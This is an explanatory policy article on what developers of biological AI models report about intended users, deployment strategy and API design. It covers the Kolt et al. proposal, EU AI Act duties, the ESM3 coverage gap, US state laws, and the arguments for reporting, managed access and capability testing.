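# Reporting an AI model's intended users, deployment strategy and API design for biosecurity

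## What developers are asked to report, and the background needed to follow it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general models at a given time, and the companies that build them know far more about them than governments do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers narrow this gap by reporting safety information to governments, other developers and independent experts. Such reporting is long established in aviation, finance and healthcare. The paper's ten authors worked at universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind. They circulated it in April 2024 and published it in a conference volume that October.

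Two appendices apply the scheme to particular dangers, one in cybersecurity and the other in biosecurity, the work of protecting people, animals and plants from harmful pathogens and toxins. The biosecurity appendix is a table of ten items that developers "could report". Item four under the heading "Development and deployment" is a "Description of intended user base and deployment strategy". The examples in brackets are "laypeople or a particular research or practitioner community, API design and deployment". The entry doesn't define these terms or include a form to fill in.

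Developers are asked to report three things. The intended user base is whoever the developer says the model is for, such as the general public, biologists, or perhaps one approved group of laboratories. The deployment strategy is the developer's plan for who gets the model, in what form, in what order and under what conditions. API design concerns the technical channel between users and the model. An API, or application programming interface, lets a user's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a hosting company's computers and get answers back, and the developer decides what may pass through the API.

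Kolt and colleagues seem to have meant API design as one example of a deployment strategy. It deserves its own reporting field, though, because two companies with the same stated plan, such as "open to paying customers", can build APIs that differ greatly in what users can do and what the company can see.

The authors wrote "could" rather than "must". They thought developers might adopt the scheme voluntarily, or lawmakers might include it in rules such as the US executive order on AI then in force or the European Union's AI Act. They argued for including governments mainly because officials who cannot see how developers design a model and how people use it are badly placed to decide what regulation should target. If a developer reported new biological capabilities, national security experts could ask for further tests.

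### Who would see the answer

Kolt and colleagues sort everything a developer might report into three categories, and the category determines who receives it.

| Category | Items in the biosecurity table | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Biology-related training data; methods of optimising the model for particular biological capabilities or having it call biological tools; evaluations of its skill in biological science; intended users and deployment strategy | Government only |
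| Risks and harms | How the developer tested for dangerous biological capabilities; what the tests found; records of people using those capabilities or breaking usage policies | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Measures to reduce dangerous capabilities and outputs; monitoring and control of use, including identity checks; procedures for incidents | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

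The entry on users and deployment therefore goes only to officials. A company's product plans are commercially sensitive, and the authors wanted rival companies to take part. Under a principle they call reciprocity, a developer receives other companies' information on risks and mitigations only if it contributes its own, and companies do not see their competitors' development and deployment details. The authors expected the government recipients to be bodies such as the AI safety institutes that the United States and the United Kingdom had recently set up. They added that a specialist biosecurity agency might be better at reading the biological part than one central office.

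Officials would need the neighbouring items to interpret item four. What "for laypeople" means depends on whether the developer trained the model on a large store of laboratory protocols or left them out. Likewise, a model tuned to predict how pathogens interact with their hosts has a narrower natural audience than a chatbot that handles undergraduate biology well, whatever the developer lists as the intended users.

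The boundary between the categories is less clear than the table suggests. The cybersecurity appendix lists API specifications under mitigations, as part of a technical description of how users interact with the model, alongside auditing practices and the issuing of credentials. Participating rivals and outside experts would therefore receive API specifications in the cyber case, which only officials receive in the biological one. The cybersecurity appendix also has two entries on intended use but none on intended users. The two entries cover whether the model is for offensive or defensive cyber operations, and whether it is for developing software, firmware, hardware or cryptography.

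The categories overlap even within the biosecurity table. Identity checks on users and limits on access to dangerous capabilities count as mitigations, but a developer could hardly describe a plan for reaching "a particular research community" without mentioning them. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and do not try to draw a precise line. Under their choice for item four, biologists outside government would not learn which research community a model was meant for, although they are probably among the people best able to judge whether that community is a safe audience for it.

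### Weights, APIs and two kinds of model

What a developer can report under item four depends on whose computers hold the model. A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs become useful. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on without the developer seeing it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access to a model. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next three, outsiders can use it through a finished application such as a chatbot, an API that other people's software can call, or an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. The developer keeps the weights at all four of these levels. The three most open levels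 cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The weights are released alone, with the training data and code under a restrictive licence, or with the training data and code and no restrictions on any of it.

A company can shut down an API or fix a fault in it for every user at once, but it can't reverse the release of downloadable weights. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can remove a model's weights, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still find a saved copy.

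Kolt and colleagues expected reports both from developers that offered their models only through an API, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and from those that published weights, such as Meta and EleutherAI. OpenAI has since done both. For an open-weight release, the part of item four about API design may be blank.

An official also needs to know what type of model a developer is reporting on. The general public uses general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, for many kinds of tasks. Biological AI tools are trained on biological data and predict or design things such as proteins or genomes. Well-known examples are AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and RFdiffusion, which proposes new protein structures.

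Biological design tools and language models also differ in who can afford to make them. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that training RoseTTAFold, another protein-folding tool, took about four weeks on eight chips and would have cost about US$10,000 at the prices of the time. The reported figure for GPT-4, then the leading language model, was US$63 million. University laboratories and start-ups therefore build many of the biological tools, and they usually publish the weights. Most of these developers are not the companies Kolt and colleagues wrote for.

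A developer can train a chatbot to decline requests that look dangerous. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that this technique transfers poorly to biological models, because their input is usually a sequence or a structure, which doesn't show the user's purpose. They conclude that external controls must provide most of the protection for such tools, and they rank access control as the most consequential. This bears directly on item four, because it makes the deployment plan a large part of a biological AI tool's safety plan.

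### What biological misuse involves

Biological misuse means making, obtaining or releasing a pathogen or toxin to cause disease, death or incapacitation. Chan and colleagues distinguish it from biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research.

No model does this by itself, because turning an idea into harm also requires getting materials and equipment, laboratory work, testing, production in quantity and release, and most of that happens away from a computer. Moulange and colleagues note that what a design tool produces is only information until somebody turns it into a physical agent. Much biosecurity policy therefore focuses on the companies that make DNA to order, which can check both the sequence and the customer.

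History suggests that physically making a biological weapon is hard. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to produce a working one, even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) attributes the failure partly to gaps in understanding and to laboratory problems that the cult could not solve even with written protocols. The cult may have lacked some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and rarely write down. The Soviet and Iraqi state programmes had a different problem: coordinating large teams in secret.

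From cases like these Sandbrink, who later co-wrote the reporting proposal, drew a distinction that still frames much of the discussion. Language models might lower the barrier to misuse by explaining a subject to beginners, helping with planning and suggesting why an experiment went wrong. Biological design tools, Sandbrink's name for AI tools that help design proteins or other biological agents, might instead raise the ceiling by letting skilled people make things that nobody can make now. Sandbrink called many of these risks speculative, and later studies of how much AI helps have given mixed results.

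If the distinction is right, neither "laypeople" nor "a particular research community" is a reassuring answer on its own when a developer reports its intended users. Laypeople have the most to gain from a chatbot's help but are the least able to act on it. Specialists using a design tool could carry the work through, although nearly all of them have no wish to do harm.

Sandbrink also expected the two kinds of model to converge, and they have begun to. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can now operate specialised biological tools for users who type instructions in ordinary language. They also class some biological models as general-purpose within biology, because researchers can adapt them to many tasks. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a set of language-model agents that helped junior researchers plan and carry out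 successful gene-editing experiments.

This complicates reporting a tool's intended users. A developer may say in good faith that its tool is for structural biologists, then find that much of the traffic comes from language-model agents working for people with no training in the subject. It is unclear how much this affects the overall risk, and Bengio and colleagues found little research on it.

### One protein-design model, released three ways

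Suppose a company trains a model that proposes sequences for proteins of whatever shape the user specifies. The company could publish the weights for anyone to download, keep the weights and open an API to everyone who registers, or open the API only to laboratories it has vetted. (Moulange and colleagues also mention publishing a database of finished predictions, which gives people results without giving them the model.) The model is identical in each case, and the company's entries under item four might look like this.

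| Field | Public download | Open API | API for vetted laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Protein engineers | Protein engineers | Protein engineers at approved laboratories |
| Deployment strategy | Weights on a public site from a set date, under a licence | Anyone with an account; the company can suspend users or close the service | Laboratories apply; the company admits them in stages against stated criteria |
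| API design | None | Limits on volume; what the company logs and screens; whether users can fine-tune the model or connect agents to it | The same details, plus how credentials work and what each laboratory may do with them |

The row for intended users hardly changes, and an official would learn very little from it alone. It becomes useful alongside the deployment strategy, because the official can then compare the people the model is for with the people who can get it. These groups differ greatly for the public download, which the company intends for protein engineers but which anyone with an internet connection and adequate hardware can have. The open API narrows the difference only slightly, though it does give the company a list of accounts. With the vetted API, the groups should nearly coincide if the vetting works.

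An official would also learn from the deployment strategy how much time there is to act. If the company plans to offer the model for download, a report that arrives a week after the release is too late, because nobody can undo the release. If it plans an API, the official can still raise a concern after launch, and the company can respond by tightening the limits or withdrawing a feature. Staged admission gives both of them more time, since the company can look at how the first laboratories use the model before admitting more.

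The open API and the vetted one are easiest to judge by their design. If the company keeps no logs, it could not later tell an investigator what a suspicious account had designed, however carefully it had chosen its customers. If it keeps logs but lets customers fine-tune the model, the official would want to know whether a customer could restore an ability that the company had deliberately left out. For the vetted API, it also matters whether a credential belongs to a named person or to a whole institution, where several people might share it.

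Some developers already limit access to vetted users. Google DeepMind has restricted its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers, according to Bengio and colleagues. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider "trusted access" to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, for vetted developers and US government partners. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a public safety document for a later version, has a section on trust-based access. At least one frontier developer therefore now publishes some of the information that Kolt and colleagues would have developers send only to governments.

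An official could not tell from the table alone whether the release was dangerous, because that depends on what the model can design, which the company would report under other items. If those items showed that the model was good only for industrial enzymes, the official could reasonably allow the public download. If the tests showed that it could produce working variants of known toxins, the same official might object to the vetted version too, or at least ask to see the list of laboratories.

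## What the law requires developers to say about users and deployment

Kolt and colleagues listed what developers could report, and by December 2026 lawmakers had made parts of that list compulsory. No rule, however, requires developers to state explicitly who their model is for. The European Union comes closest, requiring makers of general-purpose models to document what tasks a model is for and how they distribute it, and makers of the most advanced models to explain much more. California requires a short public statement of intended uses, and New York will do so from January 2027. The US federal government also required developers to report, with a special threshold for biological models, but only from October 2023 to January 2025.

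The European rules come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. *Annex XI* of the Act lists what the maker of a general-purpose model must document for regulators, and *Annex XII* lists what it must tell companies that build products on the model. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out ways to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on the most advanced models, describes the Model Report, a safety document that developers send to the Commission's AI regulator, the AI Office. The two American laws in the table are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act.

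| Rule | Intended users | Deployment strategy | API design | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | Nothing on users as such; intended tasks and acceptable use policies | Release date, methods of distribution, licence | Technical means for building the model into other systems | AI Office, on request |
| Annex XII | As in Annex XI | Release date, methods of distribution | How the model interacts with outside hardware and software | Companies building on the model |
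| Model Report | Past and expected use; assumptions about use | Versions on the market and how their safeguards differ | Affordances; safety measures and their limits | AI Office, by the time of release |
| SB 53 | Intended uses | Release date; general restrictions on use | Nothing specific | The public |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Nothing specific | The public |

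### What every general-purpose model needs in Europe

Annex XI requires developers to describe the tasks they intend a model to perform and the kinds of AI system that can incorporate it, but they could do this without mentioning users. For example, an entry that lists answering virology questions would read the same whether the developer intended the model for undergraduates, vaccine researchers or the general public. The acceptable use policy may help a little, because developers sometimes use it to bar certain customers as well as certain conduct.

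The annex covers deployment better. An official should at least be able to tell a public download from an API by the "methods of distribution", and the licence shows what people may do with a downloaded copy. The official would still not learn the order in which different groups get the model, or what they must prove first. This matters for the vetted protein-design API described earlier, because its deployment plan consists mostly of that order and those conditions.

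On API design, developers must describe the instructions, infrastructure and tools that another company needs to integrate the model. This description is for the customer's engineers and need not cover logging, volume limits or fine-tuning, which matter to a biosecurity official. Annex XII comes somewhat closer to what the official needs because it requires an account of how the model interacts with outside software, which should reveal whether the model can operate other tools. However, that account goes to business customers.

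The Code includes a Model Documentation Form for this information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers licensing and distribution, intended and approved uses, and the platforms and software the model depends on. Companies that sign the Code keep the completed form for at least ten years. They normally answer requests from business customers within 14 days, and requests from the AI Office by the deadline it sets.

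The AI Office has to request its documentation, however, while developers must give business customers theirs without being asked, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This nearly reverses the government-only rule that Kolt and colleagues proposed for such details. The difference probably reflects the purpose of the two documents. Annex XII is meant to help a company understand the model it is building into a product, and such a company would already know most of the distribution plan.

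Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either document if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and don't charge for it. The exemption doesn't cover models that count as among the most advanced. An exempt developer can put a general-purpose model on a download site without telling regulators what tasks it is intended for.

Companies that adapt someone else's model are mostly exempt as well. The Commission treats them as providers only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose a start-up trains a general language model further on virology papers and sells it to vaccine laboratories. The intended users have changed, but the start-up has probably used far less than a third of the original computation, so it does not have to give the AI Office any documentation. The original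 developer's documentation still describes a model for the general public. Even a start-up above the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the new training data.

### What makers of the most advanced models must explain

EU law imposes heavier duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those with capabilities at or beyond the frontier that could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

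The Annex XIII criteria that the Commission may consider include a model's number of registered end-users. A model is also presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. These criteria measure reach and don't account for users' skills. A design tool with 300 expert virologists as customers would therefore score very low, although a biosecurity official might worry about it more than about a popular writing assistant.

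A developer in this class must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It can show that it does so by following the Code, which commits signatories to writing a Model Report before they put a model on the market. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes how people have used the model and how it "is expected to be used". It also covers the versions on the market, the topics on which the developer wants the model to refuse instructions, and the model's affordances.

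Affordances are what a model's set-up lets it or its users do. An API that lets customers fine-tune the model, connect it to laboratory software or send thousands of requests an hour creates different affordances from a chat window. A developer could hardly describe these affordances without mentioning the API, even though the Code has no heading for API design. The description need only be "high-level", so it can be quite vague.

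Measure 7.3 is probably more useful to an official. It requires signatories to explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. An official can check those assumptions later, for instance by asking how much of the traffic came from AI agents. The measure also requires signatories to describe their safeguards and the limitations of those safeguards. The safeguards have to suit the way the developer releases the model, and one example in the Code is limiting API access to vetted users.

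The Code also lists sources of risk that signatories must consider. Appendix 1.3.3 includes several that bear on users and deployment:

- access to tools, including other AI models, and the ability to run at high volume
- release and distribution strategies
- how easily an attacker could remove the safeguards
- the number of business users and end-users, including people who reach the model through another company's product
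- the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors.

The entry on malicious actors goes beyond the scheme of Kolt and colleagues, whose item four covers only intended users. Developers who follow the Code must also consider who might misuse the model and how capable those people are. They must do this for biological weapons because Appendix 1.4 requires every signatory to examine the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The appendix covers both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the harm they could do, which is close to Sandbrink's distinction between chatbots and design tools.

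Signatories then describe how they identified the risks and what they found. The Model Report does not have to include a user count or customer profile, so two developers could both comply while giving the AI Office very different amounts of information. Small and medium-sized companies may also give less detail.

### When the AI Office receives a report, and when developers must update it

A developer must normally submit its Model Report to the AI Office by the day the model goes on the market. Measure 7.7 requires the report to be unredacted, except for information that national security law requires the company to withhold. The AI Office usually learns of the model earlier, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. That notice does not have to describe the intended users.

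If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit its full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it sends an interim report explaining why it thinks the risks are acceptable and describing any major changes in the wider risk picture. The interim report can leave out the description of expected use and the assumptions behind it. If the company releases the model's weights for public download, they could therefore circulate for three weeks before the AI Office reads who the company expected to use them.

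Measure 7.6 also requires signatories to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. Examples include material changes in the model's affordances, such as access to new tools, and in how people use it. If a company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before the new version reaches the market. Otherwise it must finish within a "reasonable" time and then give the AI Office the confirmed update within five business days. Companies must also update reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

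It is less clear what happens when a developer gives more people access to an unchanged model. Suppose the company with the vetted protein-design API opened it to everyone with an account. This would surely be a material change in use if the safety case rested on vetting. But the rule about finishing an update before release refers to a change to the model, and the company could argue that a new customer policy isn't one. The Code's definition of a model treats versions with different safeguards as distinct, which weakens that argument if vetting counts as a safeguard. The Code also recognises that companies may change the future business plans they submit, so a deployment strategy in a Model Report is not a commitment.

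The public may see less of the report than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. The summary has to describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but it does not have to name the expected users.

### Who has signed, and what changed in 2026

The European Commission's web page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the Model Report. The list does not include Meta, or DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese makers of widely used open-weight models. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign on the grounds that the Code restricts innovation.

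A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same legal duties. It must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them, and it may organise the information differently. Officials could then find it hard to compare, for example, Meta's account of expected use with OpenAI's.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

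The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since late July 2026 and left most of this unchanged. It postponed rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment, but did not amend the articles that define systemic risk and set out the duties of general-purpose model developers. It also rewrote a paragraph under which the Commission could approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. The new paragraph requires the Commission only to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result, so the Code looks likely to stay voluntary.

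The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over finished products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. A chatbot from the company that trained the model would normally qualify. The office's officials can inspect premises, examine records and impose fines. At least for such products, they could use these powers to compare what a developer wrote about its users with the company's own data.

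### Why a specialised biological tool may owe nothing

All of these European duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not specify whether many tasks within one science are enough. Under a simpler test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

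But many biological AI tools generate other kinds of output. One example is ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. It can predict shapes, suggest what a protein does and design new proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that ESM3 does not seem to meet the Commission's test, because its output is a string of amino acids or a set of coordinates.

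The smallest version of ESM3 is free to download for research, while users can reach the two larger ones only through an API with safety filters. Item four is about this kind of choice, but EvolutionaryScale apparently has no duty under the AI Act to explain it to anyone, so an official would miss the reasons for it.

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, argues that the Commission could close the gap without new legislation. It could accept that protein and DNA sequences are a language, since the guidelines don't require the language to be human, and ESM3 processes and generates sequences in which different combinations carry different meanings. It could also use an exception in the guidelines, under which a model that fails the test still counts if it "exceptionally" shows significant generality and can do many distinct tasks well.

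The argument about language seems the weaker of the two. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it added that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. A footnote to the guidelines does extend "text" beyond ordinary prose to computer code, but protein sequences don't let a model discuss a contract or plan a journey. The Commission also says that a model of weather patterns or physical systems falls outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, even if its training used 10^24 operations.

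The exception is more promising, because ESM3's tasks are varied by the standards of biology. The Act leaves open whether they are varied enough. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and broad training should count as general. Another lists text, audio, images and video as the typical outputs of such models. ESM3's smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, fits the first description but not the second.

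Qureshi and colleagues find further support in Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences among the input and output types to consider when designating a model. This shows that lawmakers had biology in mind, but not that they meant to include specialised tools, since a chatbot that also reads DNA sequences would fit the same words. And the Commission can use Annex XIII only for a model that is already general-purpose.

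Published figures for the computation used to train ESM3 conflict. Qureshi and colleagues give about 10^24 operations for the smallest version, whereas Hopkins gives that figure for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. Hopkins's account is more plausible. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by six and by the number of training tokens, the small units into which developers divide data. For the smallest version's 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, the result is about 6.5 × 10^21. So unless the company ran through the data many times, the smallest version, which anyone can download, falls well below the Commission's threshold of 10^23 and would fail the test on computation as well as the one on language.

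How much the gap matters depends partly on how dangerous these tools are, and the evidence in this case is thin. Qureshi and colleagues judged from the model's documentation, without any experiments, that ESM3 might make four of seven broad steps towards a biological attack easier. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether such tools add much risk. A sceptic could accept their reading of the law and still think that Europe has lost little. The counterargument is that a reporting duty is useful precisely when officials don't yet know how dangerous a model is.

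In practice, neither of Hopkins's routes would achieve much alone. If the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, EvolutionaryScale would owe the documentation in Annexes XI and XII, which the AI Office sees only on request. To require a Model Report, the Commission would also have to designate the model individually, because even the largest version used about a tenth of the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. Models developed solely for scientific research would remain outside the Act, and university laboratories make many of the tools in question.

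Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy, preferably combined with revised guidelines. Hopkins is wary of designating models one by one, because the results could be uneven and the AI Office might not learn of some models. A more thorough remedy would be to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. Legislators had the Act open for amendment in 2026 but did not make this change. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest putting AI provisions into separate biosecurity legislation, such as the proposed European Biotech Act, and adding biological models to the EU's export control list, although export controls would not address misuse inside the EU.

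The Commission appears not to have answered the argument publicly. It still could, because the guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, and the Commission has promised to review them as technology changes. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until the Commission or the Court acts, the developer of a biological tool can reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

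The Act may still cover some of the risk indirectly. A language model that operates a biological tool does generate language, and the Code lists access to other AI models as a source of risk. The developer of a frontier chatbot may therefore have to consider what its customers could do with ESM3, even though ESM3's own developer does not have to.

### The United States

The United States once had a rule that covered specialised biological models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of powerful "dual-use" models to report to the federal government. It set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. On Hopkins's figure, the largest ESM3 model would have exceeded the lower threshold about tenfold, and the rule would have applied whether or not proteins count as a language.

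The order required less reporting about deployment than Kolt and colleagues later proposed. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model weights and how those weights were protected, and the results of tests in which people tried to draw out dangerous capabilities. Those tests had to cover help with biological weapons. The order did not require companies to describe the intended users or the API.

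In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned for the next six months, and then to answer the department's questions. The proposed rule had no lower threshold for biological models, so it would have excluded most of the specialised tools that the order covered. Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

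The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* describes federal policy since then as largely hands-off and notes efforts to block state regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Even so, the states have produced the main American rules on what developers must disclose.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that releases such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, must publish a report on its website giving the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their assessments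 of catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A statement of intended uses has the same weakness as Europe's statement of intended tasks, since "scientific research" could describe a doctoral student's work or a hobbyist's. The wording on restrictions may allow a larger omission. If a company removed some safeguards for a few approved laboratories, those terms might not count as generally applicable, and the public report could omit them, even though they are what a biosecurity official would most want to know about. SB 53 doesn't mention API design, and it lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety.

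New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Legislators then amended it to follow California's law closely, including on intended uses and restrictions, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. The act sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Both states set their threshold at 10^26 operations, about a hundred times the figure for the largest ESM3 model, so neither law covers biological models of that size, as the federal order's biological threshold once did.

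Federal biosecurity proposals have focused on a later stage, when someone orders synthetic DNA. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders and customers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill from early 2026, would require the companies to do this screening. Under this approach, the government would not learn who uses a protein-design model, and the first check would come when someone tried to order the DNA.

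## Three views on what governments should be told

Under the laws in force in December 2026, officials learn little about who uses AI models for biology, and nothing about who uses many specialised tools. Experts disagree about how to fix this, and some doubt that it is the right problem to fix. One group wants developers to tell the government whom a model is for and how they will release it, early enough for officials to respond (the reporting view). Another wants developers to check who their users are and monitor what they do (the access view). A third wants to identify dangerous models by testing for clearly defined capabilities, while keeping the burden on the rest of biology low (the testing view).

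### The case for reporting before release

The reporting view assumes that a capability's danger depends on who can use it and how. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a method from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI for assessing what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions. Capability tests cover only the first of these. To assess the other two, an official needs information about users and deployment, which often only the developer has before release. Intended users are unlikely to be attackers, but the deployment plan shows how easily an attacker could gain the same access.

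Kolt and colleagues gave three reasons for reporting in general: it makes people aware of risks, pushes companies towards safer practices, and lets governments see enough to regulate sensibly. The push towards safer practices is probably weakest for item four, because rival companies can't learn from an entry they never see. Writing the entry might still do some good inside the company, since somebody has to state whom the model is for.

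Item four mainly concerns what governments can see. Aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products, but AI has often surprised regulators. Kolt and colleagues give the example of the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models. They also wanted developers to report a model's current and expected applications, along with usage trends and statistics. Officials could then compare a model's planned uses with how people actually used it.

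They did not specify when a developer should report. It might be a set number of days before or after release, or whenever a model crossed some threshold of capability or risk. But they hoped officials would ask for further tests, which are most useful while the developer can still change its plans. The deployment plan also affects which tests make sense. If customers will be able to fine-tune a model, an evaluator should test fine-tuned versions, and if the model will operate other biological tools, the evaluator should connect those tools before testing it.

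Keeping the entry from competitors should meet most objections about trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues would also let a company share its most sensitive information with only some government bodies. For reporting required by law, they suggest "safe harbours" that would protect a company from legal liability arising from its reports. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith.

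Europe now requires reports of roughly this kind, and early experience with them gives the reporting view some support. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that officials will struggle to compare companies' biological risk evaluations because methods, baselines and formats differ. It also finds that companies have largely evaluated standard releases to outside users. They have given less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which may change a model's biological risk considerably. Officials can't judge whether the tests covered every form of a model unless they know all the forms in which the company offers it.

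A company's own staff are also users of its models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers should disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models they run internally, partly through confidential reports to regulators. The paper is about models that do engineering and AI research, but the same gap in reporting could arise in biology, because a report timed to the public release would arrive after the company's own scientists had started using the model.

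### The case for checking users

A developer could truthfully report that its model is for vaccine researchers and still let anyone open an account. Describing the intended users doesn't prevent other people from using the model, so on the access view the developer's main duty should be to control who can use it.

Carter and Butchello (2026) make the fullest case for this in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Managed access means giving a tool only to users who meet stated criteria, which grow stricter as the tool's risk rises. Carter and Butchello would leave the least risky tools open to everyone.

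They argue that managed access directly lowers the chance that someone will use a tool for harm and also makes other safeguards possible. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out the developer's filters or watermarks. If the model stays behind an API, the filters stay in place, and the host can notice an unusual number or pattern of requests and ask the user about it. Several of their interviewees thought that even simple monitoring of this kind would help.

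Biologists already accept similar rules for some data. Researchers who want human genome data generally have to meet strict criteria. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and agree to its terms.

Carter and Butchello also argue that controls don't always reduce access. A model's weights are of little use to a biologist who can't write code or doesn't have the hardware to run them. An API can supply the computing power and a simpler way to use the tool, so it could reach more scientists than a public download. Carter and Butchello worry more about how hosts decide who is legitimate, because the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

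In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) reach a similar conclusion by considering the obvious alternative, in which a host lets everyone in and blocks dangerous requests or results. Since a sequence doesn't reveal its user's purpose, a filter on a protein-design tool would have to work out what the resulting molecule would do in a living body.

Feldman and colleagues think no current filter can do this reliably. Users can get round keyword filters. Software that compares a new sequence with those of known pathogens will miss a harmful design that doesn't resemble any of them. Databases of what proteins do are incomplete, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether something will be toxic or cause disease. A host that relies on filters must therefore either block much legitimate research or let through things it doesn't understand.

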